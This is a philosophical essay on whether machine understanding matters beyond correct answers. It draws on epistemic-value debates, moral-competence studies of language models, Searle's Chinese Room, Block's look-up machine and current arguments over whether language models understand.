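Suppose a buyer has one of two machines and is equally likely to have either. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, perhaps because only the first understands its subject. She can check her machine's answers but can't see inside it, so the answers are her only evidence of which one she has.

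Before the machine has answered anything, the chance that its first answer will be correct is halfway between the two rates, 77.5%. Then it gets one right. The better machine was more likely to do so, and the chance that she has it rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. The chance that the next answer is correct is now

(0.95² + 0.60²) / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.81

If someone told her that she had the better machine, the figure would be 95%. If she had the worse one, it would be 60%. So one correct answer leaves her a long way from what she could learn by finding out which machine it is. The gap closes as correct answers accumulate:

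| Correct answers in a row | Chance that she has the better machine | Chance that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 | 61% | 81% |
| 5 | 91% | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 95% |

After twenty correct answers in a row, she would learn almost nothing new about the next answer by looking inside the machine. The record doesn't have to be perfect. Even the better machine would get twenty in a row right only about 36% of the time, and if nineteen of the twenty were right, the chance that she had the worse machine would be only about one in 775.

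This is a strong point for the indifferentist. But the calculation assumes that each machine's rate stays fixed, that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and that the buyer can recognise a correct answer. The first assumption holds only while the questions are of the same kind. After seeing twenty correct answers about one kind of case, she may still know very little about how the machine will do on another.

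### When the cases change

LOOK-UP and EQUATION can show how quickly a change of cases matters. On the published test, LOOK-UP leads by 83% to 76%. Suppose, again as an illustration, that some of a user's questions are of a new kind, on which LOOK-UP always fails and EQUATION keeps its 76%. If n is the share of new questions, LOOK-UP is right for 0.83 × (1 − n) of the total, and the two programs are level when

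0.83 × (1 − n) = 0.76

This gives n = 0.07 / 0.83, or about 8.4%, so LOOK-UP loses its lead once about one question in twelve is new. If one in five is new, LOOK-UP is right 66% of the time and EQUATION is ten points ahead.

The result depends heavily on EQUATION staying 76% accurate on new questions. If it were right on only half of them, the break-even share would rise to about 12%. If it got them all wrong, as LOOK-UP does, LOOK-UP would stay ahead however many there were. EQUATION might do worse on falls longer than any in the table, because the object has time to gain more speed, air resistance grows with speed, and the formula leaves air resistance out. So a machine can represent a real dependence and still do badly on new cases if they also depend on something it leaves out.

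The buyer might also add entries to the table as new questions come in, as Carlini recommends when a system fails outside its training. Whether that is cheaper than using a formula depends on how many new questions come in and how hard their answers are to measure. She usually won't know the share of new cases in advance, and how badly real AI models do on them has to be measured by experiment.

### Errors, what-ifs and explanations

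The calculation so far treats every failure as equally bad. But a wrong distance can kill a parachutist, while a designer who gets no answer only has to look elsewhere. People often say that a machine that understands will notice its own errors, which would be valuable even if the machine weren't right more often.

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), a research proposal, builds this view into its definition of understanding, under which a machine understands a statement to the degree that it passes five tests. It must check the statement against what it already holds and give a reason for its verdict, connect the terms to things it already represents, derive consequences by steps a user can trace, do any computations the terms require, and report the limits of what it covers, refusing questions outside them.

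LOOK-UP would do rather well on the last test, because a programmer could easily make it return "no entry" for any time missing from its table. EQUATION returns 19.6 metres for a two-second fall whether the object is a brick or a feather, with no warning that the feather's result is wrong. A physicist who understands the formula knows that it leaves out air resistance, but nothing in the formula represents that fact. So a machine can contain the law without being able to detect where the law fails, and a buyer who cares about unflagged errors might reasonably choose the table.

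Answering what-if questions fits the instrumental view more easily. A parachute designer wants to know how fast a jumper would land if the canopy were a tenth larger, before anyone has sewn one. A table of observations covers only what someone has observed, and most designs are never built. She wants a machine that understands how speed depends on area simply because she needs correct answers about cases that don't exist yet.

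The benefit of explanation is harder to identify. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test a number such as 641, someone sets up that many dominoes in an input stretch and knocks over the first. The falling chains then test whether the number can be divided by smaller ones. A machine that tracked every domino could predict without error which would fall and when. According to the paper, it would still lack the explanation of the result, which is that 641 is prime.

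The explanation adds no correct answers to questions about these dominoes, since the tracker could simulate 642 dominoes as accurately as 641. It does save work, because anyone who knows what the network tests can see at once that 642 is even. It also applies to a computer that does the same test with electronic switches, whose behavior a domino simulator could not predict. These advantages in speed and range are real, but a faster simulator that covered more kinds of hardware would have some of them too.

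That possibility applies to the other abilities too. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* warns that its criteria for understanding are hints about what to look for and shouldn't be used as tests, because other models might meet them without understanding. Someone who wants understanding only for what it leads to therefore has a reason to test for the abilities themselves. If a machine without understanding could catch its errors, answer what-if questions and give good explanations as reliably as one that understood, she would have no reason to value the one that understood more.

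## The view that understanding is worth having for its own sake

Goldman explains the preference for Dee over Dum as a habit that grew out of ordinary cases. Other philosophers think the preference is correct, and that Dee had something worth having for its own sake even though it led to no extra true beliefs. If they are right and the point applies to machines, EQUATION could be worth more than a table that matched it on every question.

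### The dress and its copy

Zagzebski's coffee example poses a problem for this view, because a good cup of coffee seems no better for having come from a good machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berit Brogaard thinks Zagzebski relies on the general assumption that two things are equally valuable if they have the same intrinsic properties, meaning the properties a thing has in itself, whatever its history.

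Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a thing can have final value, or value for its own sake, because of its relation to something outside it. They use cases like Princess Diana's dress, which people value more than an exact copy because it belonged to her.

People apparently want Diana's dress itself as well as the feeling of closeness to her that it gives them. If a museum secretly displayed the copy, visitors would feel just as close to her, but most of them would still be annoyed to find out. This counts against the objection that people really value Diana and want the dress only for that feeling.

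A thing's origin usually adds nothing to its value, though. Nobody would pay extra for a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana's neighbour. The view therefore needs to explain why an answer is worth more when it comes from understanding.

### Success because of skill

The best-known explanation comes from virtue epistemology, an approach to knowledge that starts from the knower's abilities. Ernest Sosa and John Greco, two of its leading defenders, treat believing as a kind of performance, like shooting an arrow. A performance with an aim can succeed, be skilful, and succeed because it is skilful.

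The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* adapts an example of Sosa's to distinguish achievements from lucky successes. An archer aims badly, sneezes as she shoots, and hits the target anyway, so she succeeds without skill. On another day she shoots well, but a trickster moves the target while the arrow is in the air, and a gust of wind happens to carry the arrow to the new position. This time she shoots with skill and succeeds, but not because of her skill. If nothing interferes and she hits the target because she shot well, her success is an achievement. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of luck spoil an achievement. Sosa and Greco hold that achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not.

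Two examples are meant to support this last claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a surgeon in the early stages of a degenerative mental disease. During a heart bypass he forgets which blood vessel to use and picks a suitable one by luck. The patient does as well as she would have with a skilled surgeon, but we think less of the operation once we know he chose by luck. The article also borrows an example from Wayne Riggs, who points out that a stolen Olympic medal lacks the value of one an athlete has earned.

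Our reaction to each example could have another explanation. The surgeon may operate again, so we could be worried about his next patient. The medal thief has wronged somebody, and we could be objecting to that. A crossword is a better test, since nobody needs the finished grid. Copying the answers from the back of the book fills it in just as correctly, but people who do crosswords would rather work them out. This isn't conclusive either, because they may do it only for the pleasure of solving.

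A common objection questions whether all achievements have final value, since some are trivial and others are wicked. Counting the blades of grass on a lawn takes some competence, and someone could carry out a genocide skilfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two replies. The first is that every achievement has some value as an achievement, but other things about it can outweigh that value, just as a hospital visit that fixes your shoulder but gives you meningitis does you some good while leaving you worse off overall. The second is that achievements are valuable by nature, in the way that pleasure is good by nature even if some pleasures are bad.

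The reply about outweighing works well for the blades of grass. It is harder to accept for genocide, where skill seems to make matters worse, not slightly better. The comparison with pleasure avoids this difficulty, but it allows that some achievements have no final value. In that case, showing that a machine's correct answer is an achievement wouldn't be enough to show that it has final value.

### From knowledge to understanding

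Sosa and Greco try to explain why knowledge is worth more than true belief by treating knowledge as an achievement, meaning a true belief that someone has because of her intellectual abilities. Jennifer Lackey's example of a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions in Chicago is a difficult case for this view. The traveller deserves a little credit, since she wouldn't have asked just anyone or believed just any answer, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. If she nevertheless knows the way, a person can have knowledge without much of an achievement of her own.

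Pritchard concludes that philosophers have valued the wrong thing and that understanding is the real achievement. In his example, a house burns down because of faulty wiring. A young child who hears this from a fire officer may know why the house burned down, but he doesn't obviously understand it, because he can't see how wiring could start a fire. To understand the fire, an adult has to connect the officer's words with what she already knows about sparks and overheating, and Pritchard credits her with that work.

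Pritchard also limits final value to strong achievements, which involve either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. If you look out of the window at ten in the evening and see that it is dark, you have succeeded through ability, but this success hardly seems worth having for its own sake. He thinks understanding why something happened is always a strong achievement. Most people have to work for it, and an expert who gets it at a glance can do so because of her expertise.

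Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, reply that some understanding is easy for everybody. In their example, Lauren wonders why her tumble-dryer has stopped and finds that someone has unplugged it. She now understands why it stopped, but she overcame no real obstacle and used no special ability. Pritchard could deny that she understands, but that would imply that people understand far less than they ordinarily think.

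Carter and Gordon also imagine Forrest, a novice fire officer who isn't particularly bright. He spots the faulty wiring because it came up in his first days of training, and he can say almost nothing about it except that faulty wiring causes fires. A scientist who has studied the wiring, the flames and the chemistry of the burned material understands the same fire far better. Carter and Gordon think the valuable thing here is the scientist's rich understanding of a whole subject. Someone with rich understanding grasps a large network of connected facts, easily answers a wide range of what-if questions, and can quickly see where a new fact fits.

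This would count against EQUATION. Even if it understands something, it represents a single relation between distance and time, which is closer to Forrest's grasp of wiring than to the scientist's. A language model that represents much of physics would be a better candidate, if it understands anything.

Carter and Gordon assume, without arguing for it, that cognitive achievements have final value. Their reasons for valuing rich understanding are that people enjoy it, admire it in others, and would rather have it than a collection of separate facts. People do have these preferences, but Goldman's explanation of the preference for Dee would also explain them, since people with rich understanding usually get more things right.

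Grimm's *The Value of Understanding* (2011) raises a different problem for Pritchard, about who deserves credit. A man comes home to find his house burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. If the chief had wrongly blamed a stray cigarette, the man would have accepted that explanation just as readily. So the chief seems to deserve the credit for the man's account being true. Grimm suggests that the man may still deserve credit for grasping the account, whether or not it is true.

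Understanding is not always the achievement of the person who understands. In the *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof one step at a time, and the boy grasps it mostly because Socrates is a skilful teacher. Grimm adds that if every small act of grasping counts as an achievement, achievements are too common to make understanding special.

### Coherence, curiosity and a sceptic

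According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kvanvig thinks that understanding a subject means grasping how one's beliefs about it fit together, and that this makes understanding more valuable than knowledge. Brogaard objects that the comparison is unfair because knowing a whole subject also requires beliefs that fit together, even though knowing a single fact doesn't. If we compare understanding chemistry with knowing chemistry, rather than with knowing one fact about it, the difference in value may disappear.

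Kvanvig later based the value of understanding on curiosity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that whatever our minds naturally drive us to seek has value for that reason, and that curiosity usually drives us to seek understanding. Grimm wonders whether this is backwards, since we may want to make sense of things because doing so is good. He also points out that a believer in astrology can enjoy the feeling that everything fits. We want to make sense of the world as it is, and the feeling alone doesn't give us that.

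Most epistemologists who write about value think that understanding is particularly valuable, but some are sceptical. Paulina Sliwa argues that anyone who knows something also understands it to some extent, and that understanding it better just means knowing more related things. If so, understanding has no value beyond the value of knowledge. Veritists, who think true belief is the only basic good of inquiry, can similarly argue that people who understand a subject are in a better position only because they have more true beliefs about it.

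Applied to the two programs, this would give EQUATION very little advantage. If a table holds the correct distance for every time anyone will enter, the formula seems to add no further truths about those falls except the general relation itself. Someone who thinks that relation is worth more than all the entries together is returning to Carter and Gordon's preference for understanding over a collection of facts.

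### The honest shopkeeper

People who doubt that understanding matters for its own sake in physics may find the idea more convincing in ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his action has no moral worth.

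The child gets the right change whatever the shopkeeper's motive, so this looks like a clear case of equal results and unequal value. Zagzebski uses a similar comparison to defend her view of knowledge. She says it is better to save a drowning child because you don't want children to suffer than because you don't want to have to give evidence to the police.

But the fault of the shopkeeper in Kant's example is his motive. He may understand well why it is wrong to cheat a child. To show that understanding has value, we need an example of a person with a decent motive who doesn't see why her action is right.

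In 2009, Alison Hills described a woman who enjoys meat but stops eating it because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Hills allows that the woman may know it is wrong, and that she does what she takes to be right. But the woman can't act for the reasons that make eating meat wrong, because she doesn't know what they are. Hills holds that an action has full moral worth only if the person acts for the reasons that make it right, and that moral understanding enables people to do so.

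This is a weaker case than the shopkeeper's. The woman gave up something she enjoyed because she wanted to do the right thing, and many people would admire her for it. A young doctor who asks a wiser colleague whether to tell a patient bad news isn't acting badly either. If understanding adds something to what they do, it seems to add less than a good motive does.

### Moral competence and its imitation

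Researchers now ask a version of Hills's question about language models. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, explains that a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate and is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the resulting worry a "facsimile problem", meaning that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

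Haas and colleagues propose tests for telling whether a model understands moral dilemmas or only gives the right answers. Models have been trained on most of the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so testers should write new ones. They should also vary each dilemma in ways that matter and ways that don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should depend on the party but not on the day. Models have sometimes failed in an even simpler way, giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply.

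Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments with six models. In the first, models and ordinary people answered questions about twelve dilemmas from published research, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the people at any of the five tasks, and several did better. The second experiment used twelve new stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the people at picking out what mattered morally in these stories.

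The drop wasn't enormous. Based on the published estimates for that task, assessors would prefer the answer from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the human answer about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The assessors may also have been responding to style. They didn't rate professional philosophers above ordinary people, which might mean that both groups reason about such cases equally well, or that the assessors couldn't recognise better reasoning. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

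*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a newer study, is more encouraging. It reports that in tests of eight models, morally irrelevant changes altered how many features the models listed but apparently affected the moral content of their answers much less. This is some evidence against pure imitation, at least the crude kind in which answers change with the wording.

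None of this research directly supports the idea that moral understanding has final value in a machine. Haas and colleagues have an instrumental reason for wanting to test for competence. They think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well across many cases, for example if a hospital used one to allocate organs for transplant. Even a model that passed every test would have shown only that it responds to the right considerations, and Kant's shopkeeper can do that too when it is in his interest.

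### Whose success is it?

To apply the achievement argument to a machine, we have to decide whether the machine's successes belong to it. When an archer hits the target, we credit the archer, not the bow. EQUATION is much like the bow, because physicists worked out the formula, a programmer typed it in, and the program multiplies three numbers. If its answer of 19.6 metres is anyone's achievement, it belongs to the physicists and the programmer.

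Language models are less straightforward because nobody wrote down the procedures they use. The people who train a model often couldn't produce its answers themselves. A model's correct diagnosis comes partly from its engineers' ability to build models, but it would be odd to credit their medical ability when they have none. Some credit may also belong to the doctors who wrote the textbooks and case reports in the training data. If the model is only repeating what one of them wrote, it is like Lackey's traveller, but if it has combined findings that none of them connected, it has a better claim to the credit.

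The fact that other people gave a machine its abilities isn't enough reason to deny it credit. Human abilities come from parents, teachers and books, and we still credit a student with the problems she solves. Socrates gets the credit for the slave boy's proof because he guided every step. If the boy went home and proved something new on his own, he would deserve the credit. By this standard, a trained model has a fairly good claim to credit, since its makers aren't guiding it when it answers a new question.

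The achievement argument also requires a performance to have an aim, and a machine meets this requirement less clearly. A heart's function is to pump blood, which it can do well or badly, but nobody gives it credit for a healthy beat. A model produces outputs that suit the aims of its makers and users, and it isn't clear that it has any aims of its own. The makers' part is especially large in moral matters. *Governing AI through character* points out that the judgments of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Claude is allowed to disagree openly and to refuse harmful requests, but other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment.

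Parents also decide much of what their children value, so this doesn't settle the matter. But children usually grow up to question their parents' values, and they have interests of their own to weigh against them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A defender of machine achievement could accept this and still credit a model with its proofs or diagnoses, where concern for others matters less.

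That claim is harder to assess because Pritchard considers only strong achievements. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in your head is remarkable, but a pocket calculator can multiply them easily. If we judge difficulty by human ability, calculators have had strong achievements for decades. Judging it by machine ability requires some idea of an average machine, which changes every few months. Gwen Bradford thinks every achievement takes great effort, so on her view a machine would have to exert itself. The electricity a data centre uses doesn't seem to be effort in the relevant sense.

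### If a machine cannot achieve anything

If machines have no achievements, that doesn't make them worth less. A vending machine gives a child the right change neither from duty nor because honesty is good for business. Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper doesn't apply to it, because a vending machine can't have moral worth. Similarly, if neither EQUATION nor LOOK-UP can achieve anything, the value of achievement gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

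The argument from curiosity doesn't help either, because neither program wants to make sense of anything. But another of Grimm's suggestions doesn't depend on credit or desire. A student who accepts Newton's second law on her teacher's word has a true belief, but her mind would reflect the structure of the world more deeply if she grasped how a change in force would change the acceleration. Grimm thinks this deeper reflection is good in itself, though he is more confident of its practical value.

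EQUATION contains a relation that LOOK-UP lacks, but that alone doesn't show that it reflects the world more deeply. Physics textbooks contain the same relation, and nobody thinks their pages are better off for it. Grimm is talking about minds that grasp the relation, so anyone who extends his point to a machine has to show that the machine grasps it as well as containing it.

A machine could still have final value in the way that Diana's dress does. A museum would rather have the first program to beat a world chess champion than a perfect copy made last week. But this value has no particular connection with understanding. If Galileo himself had measured the falls in LOOK-UP's table, a museum would want the table more than the formula.

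If understanding something is good in itself for a person, then a machine that helps its users understand is valuable as a means to that good. The machine may not need to understand anything itself. Lackey gives the example of Stella, a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately. Lackey thinks Stella's students can come to know the theory from her, and the Internet Encyclopedia's article on understanding suggests that they could also come to understand it, even if Stella doesn't. A machine could likewise give clear and correct explanations without grasping them.

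## The view that machines do not understand at all

Some philosophers think that no current kind of machine understands anything, however good its answers are. If they are right, EQUATION and the largest language model understand no more than LOOK-UP does. The best-known argument for this view is John Searle's Chinese Room.

### A room with a rule book

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to some AI researchers' claim that programs like one built by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood stories. Schank's program answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but the program could work out that he didn't, because Schank had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants.

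Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in reply to those he receives, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the symbols he receives a story and questions, and the ones he hands out answers. Eventually his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

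The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A person could follow any computer program by hand.
2. He could follow a program that gives perfect answers in Chinese and still understand no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle denies only that running the right program could ever be enough for understanding, which is a narrower claim than people often assume. He thinks that some machines understand, because he thinks human brains are machines. He also allows that people might one day build an artificial machine that understands, as long as it had the same causal powers as a brain. Whether other materials could have those powers is an empirical question for him, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. The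 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not what it is made of.

### The whole room, and a room with legs

The most common objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and since the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle thinks the system couldn't either.

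This last step is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart may weigh 300 grams, but the man does not. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the question was whether the system knows more than he does.

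Searle also argues that if taking something in, processing it and giving something out were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things. This argument works against anyone who counts all information processing as understanding, but not against someone who also requires sensible answers to unexpected questions, since a stomach can't answer questions.

Searle complains that his critics insist without argument that the system understands. This is a fair complaint, because good answers alone don't prove understanding. But his own view depends on how obvious it seems that nothing in the room understands, and the room is hard to imagine properly. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each piece of a word it produces. A man who did one a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce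 one of these pieces. Searle could reply that doing meaningless steps faster doesn't give them meaning. That may be right, but our reaction to a man with a rule book is poor evidence about a process of this size.

According to the robot reply, the program lacks contact with the world, which it could gain by controlling a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that anyone who argues this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Again, he infers that the whole robot doesn't understand because the man inside it doesn't, so his argument won't persuade anyone who accepted the systems reply.

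Other critics suggest that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the causal powers that produce understanding. But he can't say which powers those are, so his argument gives no way to test a new kind of machine for them.

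### Aunt Bertha's table

Searle does not specify what his rule book contains, but Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes exactly how his imaginary machine works. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

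When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of the pun and put it on the list.

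Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He doesn't require a machine to work as we do. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us as other people do, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, and admits that he can't say much about what a machine would need instead.

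*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A critic might, for example, ask the machine about this morning's news. Block answers that the team could update the list, or make the machine talk like a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, which could also be true of an intelligent person.

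A more common reply is that the table would have far too many entries for anyone to build it. This doesn't refute Block, because his claim is about what we mean by "intelligence", and for that the machine only has to be possible in principle. But it does mean that a real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about any topic isn't using Aunt Bertha's table, so Block's reason for calling his own machine unintelligent doesn't apply to it.

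A machine that converses well might still be using simple tricks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But Block notes that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. A machine's answers are therefore fallible evidence of intelligence, but they become better evidence as the questions get longer, more varied and less friendly.

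### Termites and Gaudí

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argues that competence usually comes before comprehension. Natural selection produced wings and eyes without understanding anything, and Alan Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic in steps so simple that it needn't know what arithmetic is. People tend to assume instead that comprehension makes competence possible, as when an architect can design a building because she understands buildings.

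Dennett compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks remarkably similar. No termite has a plan of the mound, while Gaudí had drawings and reasons for what he did. But Gaudí's brain was made of cells that understood no more about architecture than termites do, so his understanding must have come from how those cells were organised.

If that is true, it isn't surprising that the man in Searle's room understands no Chinese, because he is doing the work of the brain cells. Dennett also thinks there is no sharp line between competence and comprehension. A child who can change a light bulb understands a little about electricity, an electrician understands much more, and a physicist understands even more in some ways. Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English well, French less well, German even less and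 Chinese not at all. But he insists that the computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing, whereas Dennett thinks understanding can be built up from nothing.

Dennett better explains how understanding could exist in a world made of things that don't understand, but it doesn't follow that a particular machine understands anything. A termite colony is also a highly organised collection of simple parts, and presumably it doesn't understand architecture. We would still need to know which competences together amount to comprehension.

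### From the octopus to the chatbot

In Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, the philosopher Michael Strevens discusses Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*. Watson answered many hard questions correctly, but it also gave Toronto as a US city and the actor James Cagney as a real-life gangster. Strevens thinks it did not grasp what made its answers correct, because it relied on statistical associations between words, whereas people see the causes behind such associations. He still thinks somebody may one day build a machine that genuinely understands.

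Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing the things they describe, and eventually starts impersonating one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have nothing useful to suggest, and that a system trained only on the form of language couldn't learn its meaning.

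Bender and Koller also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied with nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, partly because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. GPT-2's failure therefore no longer supports their claim about meaning, although the claim could still be true. In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

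Queloz and Beckmann use the term "deflationists" for people who refuse to apply words like "understanding" to language models. Their list includes Bender, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain one of the main reasons for this refusal in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. You can't learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, because every definition leads only to more words, and a model trained on text seems to be in the same position. Lisa Titus argues that statistical facts about words explain the models' behavior better than the words' meanings would. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen says we assume someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on her skin, and that ChatGPT isn't part of the world in that way.

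Some deflationists argue that a language model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the goal of a system's training as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but that doesn't mean reproducing is all that people do. Millière and Buckner also deny that language models are literally machines like Block's. The models memorise some of their training text, but their capacity to do so is limited and they produce text that wasn't in it.

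Queloz and Beckmann call the other camp anthropomorphisers, and include Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever in it. Cappelen and Dever point out that we all say chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that chatbots answer questions, we are also justified in saying that they have beliefs and intentions. Block's machine is a problem for this argument, because anyone who chatted with it would say that it answered questions too, and would withdraw much of this after seeing the list.

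Others in this camp make more modest claims. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen rely on Saul Kripke's idea that you can refer to someone you know almost nothing about, because your use of the name goes back through other speakers to that person. A model's words might refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. But a child can refer to Einstein without understanding relativity, so reference alone would give a model very little understanding. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill go further and argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other concepts, since we understand the phrase "perpetual motion machine" even though nobody has ever seen one.

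The debate has changed in two ways since the octopus thought experiment. First, many models now learn from pictures as well as text, and companies also train them on people's judgements of their answers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on these judgements favours internal states that help the model get facts about the world right, so it can represent the world without having a body. Second, researchers increasingly look for the answer inside trained models, where they can trace some of the circuits behind particular outputs.

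Queloz and Beckmann reject both camps. Against the deflationists, they describe a doctor who refuses to talk about understanding and asks only what patterns a model matches. She still has to distinguish a model that responds to the causes of a disease from one that responds to the usual wording of case reports. Once she calls only the first trustworthy, they say, she is using the concept of understanding under another name. She does need the distinction, but a deflationist could accept it and still avoid the word "understanding", because to many people it also suggests experience and intention.

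### The premise that is missing

Even if the deflationists are right that no language model understands anything, it doesn't follow that a model's answers, or the model itself, are worth less. Searle's own article doesn't support that conclusion, since he had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares simulating thought with simulating the weather. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but that doesn't make the forecast worse. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist quoted by the Harvard Gazette, imagines a model that finds cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease is, and says this would be useful whether or not it counted as understanding.

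People who conclude that a machine is worth less because it doesn't understand need another premise, and a common one is that a machine without understanding will eventually fail. The Chinese Room argument alone can't support this premise. It depends on the man in Searle's room answering as well as a native speaker, so any understanding he lacks makes no difference to his answers. To predict that a machine will make mistakes, people need evidence that it lacks a kind of understanding that does affect performance.

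The Harvard Gazette reports that Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan, and that its directions were accurate 99% of the time. But when they used its answers to draw a map, they found invented roads, some running diagonally across the grid. Vafa thinks the model has no real conception of Manhattan. Even so, someone who only wanted directions has lost almost nothing. To show that the model is worth less to her, a critic would have to show that the invented roads lead to wrong directions on journeys she will make, perhaps when a street is closed.

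Another possible premise is that a machine without understanding deserves no credit for its answers. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring Jones when we learn how he does it, but the moves are still just as good for studying the games, because grandmasters chose them. Credit matters when the purpose is to find out who can do something, as in an exam or a tournament, but people rarely consult a machine for that reason. A critic would also have to show that a language model is more like Jones than like a student who has been taught.

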